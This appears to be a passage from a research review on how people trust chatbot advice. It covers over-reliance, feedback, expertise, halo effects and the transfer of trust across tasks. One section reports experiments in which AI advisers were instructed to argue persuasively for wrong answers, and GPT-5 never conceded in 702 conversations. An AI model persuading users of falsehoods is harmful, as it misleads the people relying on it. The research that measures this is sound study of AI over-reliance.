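| Adviser's record | AI adviser followed | Human adviser followed |
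|---|---|---|
| Always right | 90% | 51% |
| Right half the time | 55% | 45% |

Over the five conversations, people ended up with the AI's answer 83% of the time and the human adviser's 65% of the time. The human advisers were ordinary participants. The researchers told them which side to argue, often on subjects they knew little about, so the result doesn't show that people prefer an AI's advice to an expert's. A good record may have helped the human advisers so little because an adviser with the right answer could still explain it badly.

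When the AI disagreed with people in the first conversation, before it had any record, it persuaded 83% of them. In the last conversation, an AI that had been right every time until then persuaded 90%, which was not a significant increase. Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in these systems starts high and that people lose it when they see errors. The two rates are not fully comparable, because the AI was usually right in the first conversations but right only half the time in the last. Among conversations with the same share of right answers, a good record raised the AI's persuasion rate from 74% to 90%, so good experience may add some trust to an already high starting level.

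All five conversations took place in one sitting, and nobody earned money for being right. Three of the four experiments used students at one university. The fourth used other adults and gave every group feedback. The researchers left out people who admitted looking things up, so the experiments show how people judge an answer when they don't check it.

The AI was also instructed to defend wrong answers. A chatbot that errs by accident may defend its mistake less skilfully or concede when challenged. Despite its instructions, GPT-4.5 conceded in more than half of the conversations where it had to defend the wrong answer about the sourdough. GPT-5 never conceded in 702 conversations.

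### What a user's own knowledge adds

Someone who knows a subject can supply their own feedback, as Carl could on history but not on tax law. On questions with two options, this difference has a simple form. Suppose that the user is right with probability k, the chatbot is right with probability p, and their mistakes are unrelated. Then

share of questions on which they agree = k × p + (1 − k) × (1 − p)

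A user who is right 90% of the time will agree with a chatbot that is also right 90% of the time on 82% of questions, but will agree with a chatbot that is guessing on only 50%. She can therefore learn a good deal about a chatbot's accuracy from how often they agree. A user who is only guessing will agree with the chatbot on 50% of questions however accurate it is.

Jones and colleagues put their students in the same position as someone who was guessing. They deliberately had each student be right on two of the first four questions and wrong on the other two, so that an always-right adviser and an always-wrong one would each agree with the student twice. This removed agreement as a clue to the adviser's accuracy. Their results without feedback may therefore be too pessimistic for people who know a subject well.

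The students could also judge the adviser by the quality of its arguments. In the second experiment, when the adviser disagreed with them during the first four conversations, they adopted its answer 83% of the time if it was always right and 53% of the time if it was always wrong. Although they rejected nearly half of the second adviser's false claims, they were no less likely to follow it on the fifth question. Thinking an adviser is wrong about something doesn't seem to be enough to make people trust it less in general, at least when nobody confirms their doubts.

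More confident students were somewhat better at telling the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. Combining the conversations in which the AI's record could not reveal the answer, the researchers estimated that students who were 50% confident would adopt 83% of its right answers and 82% of its wrong ones when it disagreed with them. For students who were 90% confident, the figures were 77% and 60%. The AUC therefore rises from about 0.51 to 0.59. Confident students had no such advantage with bare hints, so the conversation seems to have given them something to test against what they knew.

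Confidence is a poor measure of knowledge, however. When students were at least 90% confident in an answer, they were wrong 45% of the time. Students who rated themselves more expert in physics, logic or probability got more questions right at the start but were no better at resisting the AI's arguments, though few claimed advanced knowledge. Students who said they enjoyed effortful thinking were somewhat harder to persuade. In the puzzle experiments too, people who enjoyed such thinking or scored higher on a short intelligence test lost less accuracy when the assistant was wrong.

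An older experiment, *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust* (Nourani, King and Ragan, 2020), compared people who had studied entomology at university for at least a year with novices, who were mostly computing students. The 116 participants saw 40 photographs of insects and other arthropods, each with a name supposedly given by an AI system. Of the 40 names, 19 were right. Half of each group saw all the correct names first, and the other half saw the wrong ones first. Participants rated their trust in the system after every five photographs.

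The trained participants who saw the correct names first changed their trust more than any other group, adjusting it when the errors began. Those who saw the errors first trusted the system less on average than everyone else. The novices kept trusting the system whichever came first. Nourani and colleagues think this was because the novices couldn't spot the errors, although the study included some easy photographs for them.

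This system attached a name and highlighted part of a picture, but it could not argue for its answers as a chatbot can. Participants also rated their trust without having to act on the answers. The experiment supports the idea that knowledge lets people supply their own feedback, but it doesn't show how well experts would withstand a persuasive conversation. Relying on AI may also weaken experts' knowledge. Shaw and Nave cite a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of doctors performing colonoscopies as evidence that repeatedly deferring to AI can make doctors worse at diagnosis without it.

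### When the chatbot admits the mistake

A user may also learn about an error from the chatbot that made it. Sen and Lee (2026), in *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*, recruited 120 people to talk for about 15 minutes with Drew, a friendly chatbot that asked about their day and favourite food. During the conversation, Drew made a false claim about health, such as that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. Later, Drew, a web page or a second chatbot called Dr. Kerry corrected the claim. All ratings in the table use seven-point scales.

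| Who corrected the claim | Fall in belief in the claim | Drew's trustworthiness | Drew's expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drew | 2.79 | 5.59 | 5.52 |
| Web page | 2.61 | 4.76 | 4.78 |
| Dr. Kerry | 3.00 | 4.79 | 4.72 |

The three corrections reduced belief in the claim by similar amounts, so Dr. Kerry's title gave no clear advantage over a web page. But people rated Drew about 0.8 points higher on both trustworthiness and expertise when it corrected itself. Some took the correction as a sign of honesty.

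Sen and Lee conclude that the chatbot, Drew, kept its credibility only when it corrected its own mistake. The experiment doesn't quite establish this, because Drew made a mistake in all three groups and Sen and Lee didn't measure trust beforehand. Drew's ratings may have fallen in every group, but by less when it corrected itself.

Higher trust after a self-correction can be reasonable, because a chatbot that catches some of its own mistakes leaves fewer for the user to find. But one participant concluded that Drew "learns and updates his sources", and a chatbot doesn't normally change its underlying model because of one conversation. The user also depends on the chatbot for both the original claim and the correction, so a self-correction isn't feedback in the sense used here. Every correction in the experiment was true, but a novice would have no easy way to tell if a chatbot replaced a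 right answer with a wrong one.

### Whether it is sensible to start out trusting

High initial reliance may be a reasonable policy if chatbots are usually right. Shaw and Nave say themselves that cognitive surrender is not inherently irrational, and that deferring to a statistically better system can even be the best choice. When a user and a chatbot disagree on a question with two options, the chance that the chatbot is the one that is right is

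p × (1 − k) / [p × (1 − k) + (1 − p) × k]

with the same meanings and assumptions as before. The result is above 50% whenever p is greater than k, so the user should go with whichever of the two is more often right on such questions.

Suppose a student expects the adviser to be right 90% of the time, and it disagrees with an answer she is 95% sure of. If people that sure are right 95% of the time, the adviser has only a 32% chance of being right, and she should keep her answer. But the students in these experiments were right only 55% of the time when they felt at least 90% sure. At that accuracy, the adviser has an 88% chance of being right, so a student who knew how unreliable her confidence was should have switched. Without feedback, then, following an adviser that turns out to be wrong may still have been a reasonable choice.

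The same defence doesn't apply to students who had seen the adviser give four wrong answers in a row. If it were right 90% of the time and its mistakes were independent, the chance of that would be 1 in 10,000. These students had good reason to stop expecting it to be right, but 61% of those who were unsure of their own answer still followed it.

Without feedback, people in these experiments relied on a bad adviser about as much as on a good one. If a chatbot is excellent on most subjects but poor on one, a user may therefore keep following its answers on that subject until something outside the chatbot reveals its mistakes.

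None of these experiments can show how often people follow wrong answers in daily life, because the researchers decided how often the AI would be wrong. The everyday figure depends on both the chatbot and the user:

share of answers that are wrong and followed = error rate × over-reliance rate

If people follow 80% of wrong answers, roughly the rate in the first puzzle experiment, a chatbot that is wrong 10% of the time will mislead them on 8% of questions. Marcoccia and colleagues note that nobody has tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same degree when the advice is usually right. People may well be less watchful with a chatbot that is rarely wrong. In the first conversation experiment, 24 students had an adviser that was right four times and then argued for a false answer, which 23 of them accepted. But even if people followed 96% of the wrong answers from a chatbot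 that was wrong 2% of the time, it would mislead them on about 2% of questions, about a quarter as many as the less accurate chatbot.

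## When credibility in one field should count in another, and when people let it

Carl, who knows history but no tax law, has found that his chatbot gets 90% of history questions right. He has to decide how much that record should raise his estimate of its accuracy on tax questions. People face the same decision with human advisers, for example when a good doctor recommends a pension fund. Psychologists studied how people make this judgment about one another long before anyone ran similar experiments with AI.

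### How much transfer is rational

Suppose that Carl could test a large group of advisers on two subjects, A and B. The correlation between their scores, r, is 0 if doing well in A has no tendency to go with doing well in B, and 1 if an adviser's score in A fixes the score in B exactly. If the relationship is roughly a straight line, the best estimate for an adviser who scores x in A is

expected skill in B = mean of B + r × (SD of B / SD of A) × (x − mean of A)

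SD is the standard deviation, which measures how widely scores spread around their mean. The last bracket is the adviser's lead over the average in A. The ratio of the SDs converts that lead to B's scale, and r determines how much of it carries over.

If advisers' scores in fields A and B both have a mean of 70 and a standard deviation of 10, an adviser who scores 90 in A has an expected score in B of 70 when the correlation between the two scores is 0, 76 when it is 0.3 and 90 when it is 1. Some transfer of trust is therefore rational whenever the skills are correlated. Someone who assumes that a chatbot with 90% accuracy in history is also 90% accurate in tax law is treating the correlation as 1.

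A weak correlation also leaves a lot of uncertainty. With r = 0.3, scores in B have a standard deviation of about 9.5 among advisers who score 90 in A, compared with 10 among all advisers.

Carl should expect less transfer from a short record, because a high score is partly luck. If the adviser's 90% comes from nine right answers out of ten, luck accounts for about two-thirds of the variation in ten-question scores, so Carl should cut the 20-point lead to about 7 points before applying the formula. With r = 0.3, the expected score in B is then 72. If the 90% comes from 90 right answers out of 100, the expected score is 75.

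The formula applies to someone who has seen none of the adviser's work in B. Once Carl has a record in B, his record in A should matter less, and a long enough record in B makes it almost irrelevant.

### The halo effect

In 1920 the psychologist Edward Thorndike examined how people in authority rated those under them. According to *Procedures in employment psychology*, an early textbook, one judge's ratings of 137 aviation cadets for intelligence had a correlation of 0.58 with the ratings for leadership, 0.51 with those for physique, and 0.64 with those for character. Thorndike's explanation, quoted in CiteOriginal's *Quoted Definition*, was that raters tended "to think of the person in general as rather good or rather inferior" and let this feeling influence their judgment of each quality. Psychologists call this the halo effect.

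Correlated ratings don't prove a halo effect, since the brighter cadets may really have been fitter and better leaders. *Performance Appraisal Part 2*, a textbook chapter on workplace ratings, distinguishes "true halo", where someone really is good at many things, from "halo error". In terms of the formula, halo error is the difference between the correlation people assume and the real one. Someone who assumes a correlation of 0.8 when the real one is 0.3 will expect the adviser above to score 86 in B instead of 76.

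*The Halo Effect* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) also distinguishes two forms of the effect. In the weaker form, people who like someone assume that the person's unknown qualities are good too. In the stronger form, liking changes how people judge qualities they can observe for themselves. The formula can justify the weaker form if good qualities tend to go together, but it offers little support for the stronger one.

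Nisbett and Wilson tested the stronger form by showing 118 students a seven-minute interview with a Belgian psychology instructor who spoke English with an accent. Half the students saw him act warmly and praise class discussion. The others saw him act coldly and explain that he gave weekly quizzes because he couldn't trust students to do the reading. Most students who saw the warm version found his appearance and mannerisms appealing, while most who saw the cold version found them irritating. About half of the first group liked his accent, but the great majority of the second group found it irritating.

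Another 34 students watched the interviews without sound and gave his appearance and mannerisms almost the same ratings in both versions. The difference therefore seems to have come from what he said. But these students couldn't hear whether his accent was the same in both.

Most students denied that their liking for the instructor had affected the other ratings. Those who saw the cold version thought instead that his looks, mannerisms and accent had made them like him less. If people are generally this unaware of how liking affects their judgments, asking them why they trust an adviser won't reliably reveal it.

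Whether an accent is appealing is a matter of taste, so the students weren't misjudging anyone's competence. Nisbett and Wilson describe a 1974 experiment by Landy and Sigall that comes closer to showing that kind of mistake. Male students rated an essay more highly when they thought an attractive woman had written it, especially if the essay was poor. In *When You're Hot, You're Hot!*, a later experiment, people rated a lecturer as a more effective teacher if they had been led to believe he was warm. It made no detectable difference whether they thought he was a professor of social psychology or of physical education. Warmth may really help someone teach, so part of that effect could be "true halo", a real link between the two traits.

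People also seem to merge the qualities that make someone trustworthy. In *A Closer Look at How Large Language Models "Trust" Humans*, Lerman and Dover (2025) had 1,000 people judge a manager, a babysitter or another person from a written description, and varied how competent, kind and honest the description made that person seem. The ratings of these three qualities were highly correlated, which Lerman and Dover interpret as a halo effect. Some of the correlation could reflect reasonable inference, because people had only a short description to go on.

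### Political agreement and skill at sorting shapes

In *Epistemic spillovers*, Marks, Copland and colleagues (2019) recruited Americans online and asked them to learn which coloured shapes were "blaps". Participants saw direct evidence of how good each adviser was at this task, along with irrelevant information about the adviser's politics. The correct answers did not depend on the shapes, so participants were right only about half the time.

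After each guess about a shape, participants saw the answer of one of four sources and then learned whether they and the source were right. Between shapes, they agreed or disagreed with political statements, such as that a lower voting age would get young people interested in politics, and saw how the same source had responded. The sources were computer programs, but participants thought they were earlier participants, each represented by a picture of an animal. Two sources agreed with the participant on 80% of the political statements and two on 20%. Participants saw each source judge 20 shapes. In each pair, one source was right about 80% of the shapes and the other about 50%.

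They then rated how competent each source was with shapes. In the last stage, they judged 120 new shapes. For each one, they chose which of two sources to consult before giving a final answer. They expected a bonus for good performance, so they had a reason to choose the more accurate source.

The table gives the results of the first experiment, in which 97 people reached the last stage, and then the results of a second, which had 101 people. If people had no preference, they would have consulted each source 25% of the time.

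| Source | Rated competence, 0 to 100 | Share of consultations | Answer changed when the source disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like-minded, 80% accurate | 75 / 72 | 33% / 33% | 62% / 58% |
| Like-minded, 50% accurate | 69 / 67 | 30% / 27% | 57% / 45% |
| Not like-minded, 80% accurate | 63 / 62 | 24% / 23% | 58% / 52% |
| Not like-minded, 50% accurate | 56 / 58 | 13% / 18% | 42% / 41% |

Political agreement affected the competence ratings about twice as much as accuracy did. On average, like-minded sources scored 12.5 points higher than the others in the first experiment and 9.5 points higher in the second, while accurate sources scored 6.5 and 4.5 points higher than inaccurate ones. In both experiments, people rated a like-minded source that did no better than guessing as more competent than an accurate source with different politics.

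The results on whom people chose to consult are less consistent. In the first experiment, people chose the like-minded guesser more often than the accurate source with different politics. In the second, the difference was smaller (27% against 23%) and not statistically significant. Overall, like-minded sources changed people's answers more often in both experiments. But when people heard from the accurate source with different politics, they followed it at least as often as they followed the like-minded guesser.

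Marks and colleagues think people consulted and followed like-minded sources because they wrongly believed those sources were better with shapes. In their statistical models, the competence ratings accounted for part of the effect of politics on whom people consulted and all of its effect on how often they changed their answers. This explanation is less certain than the effects themselves because the researchers could not assign those beliefs at random.

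A general belief that like-minded people are more capable could hardly justify these ratings for someone who had kept count. Suppose she knows that one source is right 80% of the time and another 50%, but not which is which. The like-minded source gets 10 shapes out of 20 right and the other gets 16. The odds that the other is the better source, if she started with no preference, are

(0.8 / 0.2)^(16 − 10) = 4⁶ = 4,096 to 1

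She would prefer the first source only if she already had extraordinary faith in like-minded people. But participants would have found it hard to keep track of the sources' records, because they followed four sources through 160 questions, half of them about politics, and saw each source's answer for one second. The less clearly they remembered the records, the more reasonable it was to rely on general beliefs about people.

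The procedure may also have drawn attention to politics. Just before the competence ratings, participants had to say twelve times which of two sources was more similar to them. Only those who got at least eleven right went on (63% in the first experiment and 54% in the second). They took no such test on which source was more accurate. The experiments also had no source with unknown or neutral politics, so they can't show whether agreement made sources seem better or disagreement made them seem worse.

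### How unrelated beliefs become linked

People who know a subject can sensibly judge an adviser, including a chatbot, by how often it agrees with them. In *Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization*, Weatherall and O'Connor used a computer model to study what happens when a whole community follows this rule on several questions at once. They wanted to explain why Americans who reject climate science also tend to think that widespread gun ownership carries little risk, even though the two issues are largely unrelated.

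Their model works as follows.

1. Each agent faces two unrelated questions. On each, it can choose an old option that works 50% of the time or a new one that might be slightly better or slightly worse. A doctor choosing between two pills for morning sickness is in this position. The new option is in fact better on both questions.
2. Each agent starts with a random degree of belief, between 0 and 1, that the new option is better on each question.
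3. In every round, agents try whichever option they currently favour several times, and everyone sees everyone else's results. Only agents who favour the new option produce evidence about it.
4. Each agent works out how far its beliefs are from those of every other agent: d = √[(difference on question 1)² + (difference on question 2)²].
5. It then decides how strongly to believe the other agent's reported result: belief in the result = 1 − d × m × (1 − p). Here p is how likely the agent thought such a result was beforehand, and m is the strength of its mistrust. If the formula gives a negative number, the agent uses zero.
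6. The agent changes its view of the new option more if it believes the result more, and the next round begins.

Suppose that m = 1 and p = 0.75, and that two colleagues report the same result on question 2 to an agent. Both differ from the agent by 0.4 on that question. The first agrees with the agent completely on question 1, so d = 0.4 and the agent believes the report with a probability of 0.90. The second disagrees completely on question 1, so d = 1.08 and the probability is 0.73. This is lower than the 0.75 that the agent started with, so the second report doesn't count in favour of the result. Because of the disagreement about question 1, the agent ignores good evidence about question 2 in one version of the model, and moves slightly in the opposite direction in another.

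Suppose half of the community is certain the new option is better on question 1 and the other half is certain it is worse. When mistrust is strong enough, agents learn about question 2 only from their own half. If one half gets good early results with the new option on question 2, its members keep trying it and come to favour it. The other half may have given up on that option after bad luck, and its members don't trust the first half's results, which would change their minds. An agent's view on question 1 then helps predict its view on question 2. Which half ends up with which belief on question 2 depends on chance, so the pairing varies from one run to the next.

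Weatherall and O'Connor simulated each combination of settings 1,024 times. When the community stayed divided, beliefs on the two questions were always more closely linked than in a version where agents judged each question separately. This also held when agents started with random beliefs on both questions, and when there were three questions. Stronger mistrust generally left agents with fewer true beliefs, because those who were wrong ignored the colleagues who were testing the better option.

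The agents in the model have no ideology, don't favour evidence that supports what they already think, and never lie. The rule does so much harm because everyone's evidence is equally good. Disagreement on question 1 is therefore no reason to doubt anyone's evidence on question 2, and no trust or mistrust should carry over. Weatherall and O'Connor note that mistrust can help when some sources are trying to mislead people. They also suggest that agents might learn more from each other if they based trust on their closest shared belief instead of the overall distance between their beliefs. The model shows that unrelated beliefs can become linked under this rule, but not how often this happens in real communities.

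### Medical titles and relevant backgrounds

The credibility of a professional title could similarly carry over to other subjects if readers gave a "Dr." the same credit whatever the doctorate was in. In *The Effect of Expertise Signaling when Sharing Medical Information in Opinion Dynamics*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested titles and backgrounds on mock posts about medicine on the social network X. Their 180 participants came from 27 countries, and most were in their twenties.

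Posts gained more credibility when the author's display name included "Dr." or "MD" than when it had no title. The title accounted for about 10% of the variation in how much people's belief in the medical statement changed. Li and colleagues estimate that a post from a "Dr." moved readers about 18% of the way from their initial belief to complete belief, compared with 0.3% for one from someone with no title. The effects of "Dr." and "MD" did not differ significantly.

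Three other features had no statistically significant effect: a relevant medical background in the author's profile, a link to a scientific source in the post, and the author's gender.

The experiment doesn't show whether people discount a title from the wrong field. Li and colleagues varied titles and backgrounds separately, so they never compared a "Dr." whose profile pointed to medicine with one whose profile pointed to another field. The results for "Dr." and "MD" were similar, which might mean that readers don't distinguish between a medical degree and a title that a historian can also hold. Or readers who see "Dr." above a medical claim may assume that the author is a physician.

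The result for backgrounds is also weak evidence that relevance doesn't matter, because a modest effect could easily have gone unnoticed. Li and colleagues describe the experiment as exploratory and leave it to future work to calculate how many participants are needed to detect such effects reliably.

### Experts outside their field

Linus Pauling won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and for campaigning against nuclear weapons. He later claimed that very large doses of vitamin C could treat cancer and cure the common cold. When medical researchers tested the treatment and didn't find these benefits, he accused them of fraud and careless science. *Epistemic Trespassing* (Ballantyne, 2019) uses Pauling as an example of an expert who passes judgment in a field where he lacks expertise. For Ballantyne, expertise requires both enough of a field's evidence and the skills to interpret it.

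Ballantyne considers three ways experts might defend their judgments about another field. They might argue that the other field has nothing relevant to add, which is reasonable for an astronomer dismissing astrology but hard to establish about a serious field without studying it. They might claim that evidence from their own field settles the matter, though it would then be hard to explain why the debate continues. Or they might argue that their skills carry over to the other field.

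The third defence depends partly on how close the two fields are. Ballantyne describes an experiment in which boys fired an air gun at a target under water. Boys who had learned how water bends light adapted faster when the researchers changed the target's depth. In another study, historians of other subjects interpreted documents about an American battle better than high school students did, but not as well as specialists in American history. More distant transfer often fails. For example, Brazilian children who could do sums while selling food in the street couldn't solve similar problems on paper at school.

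These studies suggest that r is higher for neighbouring fields than for distant ones, although none of them measured r as defined here. Ballantyne concludes that experts outside their field should usually be less confident. A listener can still give their expertise some weight. With the figures used earlier and r = 0.3, an expert who scores 90 in one field should score about 76 in the other, which is better than the average person's 70 but well below a specialist's 90.

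Comparing an outside expert with specialists matters most when they disagree. Suppose the outsider is right 76% of the time on yes-or-no questions in the new field, a specialist is right 90% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. When they disagree, the outsider has only a 26% chance of being right, by the earlier formula for disagreements between a user and a chatbot. Someone with no specialist to ask could sensibly give Pauling's opinion on vitamin C some extra weight because of his record in chemistry, but anyone who knew that cancer researchers rejected it should have sided with them.

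An expert's confidence may be a poor guide to whether their skills carry over to another field. Ballantyne points to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know little about a subject also lack the knowledge to notice their mistakes. Experts who are used to being right may therefore sound just as sure about a subject they don't know as about their own.

Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, argue that experts have relevant skills outside their field more often than most philosophers recognise. But they think the expert must also know whom to defer to in the new field, and take those people's opinions seriously when forming a view. A chemist who discussed vitamin C with cancer specialists and weighed their objections would come closer to meeting this condition than Pauling did.

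## Whether trust in a chatbot carries over between subjects

People who ask a chatbot about grammar and then about travel know they are using the same program, so its performance on grammar may affect how much they trust it on travel. To test this, researchers have to change what people experience on one subject and then measure their trust on another. In the few such experiments with AI systems, researchers have mostly varied the system's accuracy on the first subject.

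### One assistant, three tasks

In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 US adults work with what looked like a multipurpose AI assistant. Participants judged whether sentences were grammatical, planned one-day trips and answered questions about pictures, with ten items in each task. The researchers scripted the assistant's answers to be right on 30% of the grammar items, 60% of the trips and 90% of the pictures. They randomized the order of the tasks.

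On each item, people either let the AI answer or answered themselves, and then saw the AI's answer and the correct one. They also estimated, from 0 to 100, how likely the AI was to be right on the next item. People whose estimates were 10 points higher than others' at the end of one task started the next task with estimates about 3 points higher.

People had little idea in advance which task the AI would do badly. Among those who ended the previous task with the same estimate, starting estimates for the three tasks differed by less than 3 points on average, although the AI's accuracy differed by up to 60 points.

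The researchers also compared how people changed their estimates within a task with Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence. In this setting it says

new estimate = old estimate + (outcome − old estimate) / (n + t)

The outcome is 100 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and t is the number of answers seen so far in the task. The number n measures how firmly the person holds the starting estimate, expressed as an equivalent number of earlier answers. To find n, the researchers asked people before each task what they would think if the AI's next answer were right, and if it were wrong.

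If someone starts at 60 with n = 9 and the first answer is wrong, the rule lowers the estimate by 6 points, to 54. Participants typically moved about half as far as the rule required, which would leave this person at 57. Careless replies to the hypothetical questions would make n less accurate and make people's updating look slower than it was, so the true rate may be somewhat above half.

People relied on the AI more often when they thought it more likely to be right. The researchers estimate that 3 extra points of trust would raise the chance that someone lets the AI answer from 50% to only a little over 51%.

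### How much of this is transfer

Some people may give high ratings to everything, so they would end one task with a high estimate and start the next with another even if the first had taught them nothing. Participants did differ in this way, with starting estimates about 8 points higher for each extra point on a five-point scale of general willingness to trust automation.

Biswas and colleagues analysed the data in several ways, which deal with this problem to different degrees.

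| What predicts the starting estimate | Rise in starting estimate for each 10-point increase |
|---|---|
| Final estimate on the previous task, all people pooled | 4.3 |
| Final estimate on the previous task, allowing each person a general level | 3.0 |
| Final estimate on the previous task, comparing each person only with themselves | 0.4 (not significant) |
| The AI's actual accuracy on the previous task | 0.9 |

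The main result, 3.0, comes from a model that allows for differences in people's general level of trust. But it works out each person's level from only two starting estimates, so it may not remove these differences completely.

The last row is the best evidence of transfer. The figure of 0.9 means that people who had just seen 90% accuracy started the next task about 5 points higher than people who had just seen 30%, with a margin of error from about 3 to 8 points. General optimism can't explain that difference, because the researchers randomised the order of the tasks, so trusting people were as likely as anyone else to come from the task where the AI did badly.

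The 3.0 is for each 10 points of trust, while the 0.9 is for each 10 points of accuracy, and accuracy changed trust slowly, so the smaller figure does not mean that transfer was only a third as strong as the main result suggests. Suppose two people both start a task at 65 with n = 10 and update half as far as Bayes' rule requires. One sees the AI get three of ten answers right and ends at about 56. The other sees it get nine right and ends at about 71. Their estimates now differ by 15 points, although the accuracy they saw differed by 60. If they start the next task 5 points apart, about a third of the difference in trust has carried over, which is close to the main result. The value of n is made up, so this example shows only that the two figures can be consistent.

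Half of the data behind the 0.9 also comes from people starting their third task. By then they had all seen the AI on both of the other tasks, and differed only in which one they had seen more recently. If people remembered both tasks equally well, this half would show no effect of the previous task, and the figure for people starting their second task would be about 1.8.

Comparing each person with themselves probably understates transfer. Someone who happens to start the second task with an unusually high estimate will also tend to end it high. If they then start the third task at their usual level, the high final estimate seems to have lowered their starting estimate. With only two starting estimates per person, this can hide a real effect.

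Even with the order randomised, the experiment also can't separate the effect of accuracy from the effect of subject, because the AI was always bad at grammar and always good with pictures. People may expect any AI that writes fluently to be good at grammar, so its failures there may have lowered their trust more than equally frequent failures with pictures would have. Separating the two effects would require another group for whom the AI was good at grammar and bad with pictures.

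### Whether people should start afresh

Biswas and colleagues treat zero transfer as the rational benchmark because a system's performance can vary between tasks. But by the correlation formula for human advisers, some transfer is rational if systems that are better at one task also tend to be better at the other. If systems differ in skill by the same amount on both tasks, someone with good reason to expect a correlation of 0.3 would be right to carry over 3 of every 10 points of trust.

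The experiment can't show whether a transfer of 3 points in 10 was too much, because the researchers chose the accuracies themselves, and their choice guaranteed that transfer would mislead people. The accuracies were always 30%, 60% and 90% in some order, so the other two tasks averaged 45% for someone who had just seen the best one and 75% for someone who had just seen the worst. Participants would therefore have done best to expect less after a success, but they had no way of knowing this.

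Slow updating is harder to defend, since people changed their estimates less than their own answers to the hypothetical questions implied they should. It also makes unjustified transfer last longer. Suppose someone starts a task with an estimate that is 20 points too high, again with n = 10. After ten answers, Bayes' rule would reduce the error to 10 points on average, but someone who updates half as far would still be 15 points too high.

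### Confident errors on maths and trivia

An earlier experiment tested what happens when an AI system makes confident mistakes on one kind of question. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) showed people 60 questions, each with a simulated AI's answer and its confidence as a percentage. Participants judged whether the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on their judgement, and then learned whether they had won.

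Normally the AI was right 70% of the time, and it showed confidence of 45% to 85% on right answers and 20% to 55% on wrong ones. People could therefore do well by learning to use these percentages to judge its answers. After ten normal questions, some groups saw a run of wrong answers given with 70% to 100% confidence, and then the normal pattern resumed.

| Confident errors | Estimated change in bets afterwards | Average bet after question 40 | Correct judgements after question 40 |
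|---|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | 6.8 cents | 92% |
| 1 | −0.5 cents (not significant) | 6.4 cents | 88% |
| 3 | −0.8 cents | 5.9 cents | 82% |
| 5 | −1.4 cents | 5.3 cents | 90% |
| 7 | −1.2 cents | 5.5 cents | 86% |
| 9 | −0.9 cents | 5.8 cents | 84% |

Three errors were enough to clearly lower bets. The effect didn't grow steadily beyond five errors, but each group had only 27 to 39 people, so the differences between five, seven and nine errors may be due to chance. More than 25 questions later, people who saw five errors still bet about 1.5 cents less than the control group. By then their judgements were almost as accurate as the control group's, so they had learned to read the percentages again but remained reluctant to bet on them.

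Right answers given with low confidence also reduced bets, but by less than confident errors did.

Dhuliawala and colleagues then showed two more groups a mixture of maths and trivia questions. The confident errors appeared only in maths for one group of 31 people and only in trivia for the other 31. Bets fell by 0.94 cents on the subject with the errors and by 0.53 cents on the other subject, so more than half of the effect carried over. Boredom is unlikely to explain the fall, because bets rose over time among people who saw no confident errors.

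Two features of the experiment may have made transfer unusually strong. The researchers had ChatGPT write questions that seemed answerable but lacked a key piece of information, so that nobody could look up the answers. Knowing maths or trivia therefore didn't help, and people had to judge both kinds of question mainly by the same percentage. If that percentage had misled them on maths, they had some reason to doubt it on trivia.

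People were also betting on their own judgement of the AI, and could win by correctly saying that an answer was wrong. A smaller bet may therefore mean that someone felt less able to tell when the AI was right, not that they thought it was right less often.

### Transfer between similar tasks

How much trust carries over should depend on how similar the tasks seem. Soh, Xie and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction* with 32 people, using a real household robot and a self-driving car in virtual reality. The robot picked up objects or moved around a room, and the car parked or dealt with traffic. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they trusted the machine to do each of three tasks, watched it succeed or fail at two other tasks, and then rated the first three again.

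Trust changed most on tasks of the same kind as those people had watched. After the household demonstrations, people's trust on the task they had seen differed by an average of 0.28 points from their trust on another task of the same kind, and by 1.78 points from their trust on a different kind of task.

Soh and colleagues also report that trust changed on the other kind of task, though by less. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because they averaged the size of each change and ignored its direction. If trust had randomly risen by one point for half the people and fallen by one point for the other half, the average change would still have been one point.

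People who saw the car succeed at a hard task tended to trust it on easier ones, but success at an easy task raised trust less on harder ones. The pattern seemed to reverse for failures, with failure at an easy task lowering trust on hard ones, but this result was not statistically significant.

The researchers built several mathematical models of these changes. One of them places every task on a map and calculates the similarity of two tasks from the distance d between them:

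similarity = exp(−d²)

When someone sees the machine succeed or fail at task A for the first time, then

change in trust score for B = similarity × change in trust score for A

The model then converts the scores into levels of trust between 0 and 1. Two tasks in the same place on the map have a similarity of 1, so the whole change carries over. The share that carries over falls to 78% at a distance of 0.5, 37% at a distance of 1, and 2% at a distance of 2. The model learns the map from descriptions of the tasks and people's ratings, so it can make predictions for tasks that have no ratings.

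In this model, the similarity of two tasks is how strongly a person assumes the machine's skill at one is correlated with its skill at the other. This assumption depends on how alike the tasks seem, so it may not match the actual correlation. If Carl thinks of history and tax law as two kinds of factual question, he will transfer a lot of trust between them, whether or not chatbots that answer one well tend to answer the other well.

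The similarity between two tasks is the same in both directions, so it can't explain why success carries over more easily from hard tasks to easy ones than the reverse. Soh and colleagues accounted for this by allowing initial trust in their models to be lower for hard tasks. The models predicted trust for new people and for new tasks better than earlier models that used a single level of trust for the whole machine.

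People may find it harder to judge how similar two tasks are with a chatbot, which answers every question in the same text box, than with a robot that visibly uses its arm to lift a cup and its wheels to cross a room.

### Other systems and other languages

Trust may also carry over from one AI system to another. According to Biswas and colleagues' summary, *One Bad Apple* (Richardson, Sachin and Schecter, 2024) found that seeing one algorithm perform badly puts people off other, unrelated algorithms. Richardson and colleagues propose that the failure lowers people's belief that humans and AI can work well together, which affects their willingness to use any algorithm.

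Biswas and colleagues also describe a 2025 study of moral judgement by Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis. People who had seen one AI do something harmful became more suspicious of AI systems in general, and this spread of suspicion was stronger than it was when a human did the harm.

Transferring trust between unrelated systems is usually harder to justify than transferring it within one system, because the systems may have little in common. It can still be reasonable for someone with hardly any experience of algorithms, because the first one provides most of their evidence about what algorithms are like. A person who has used dozens should learn much less about the others from one failure.

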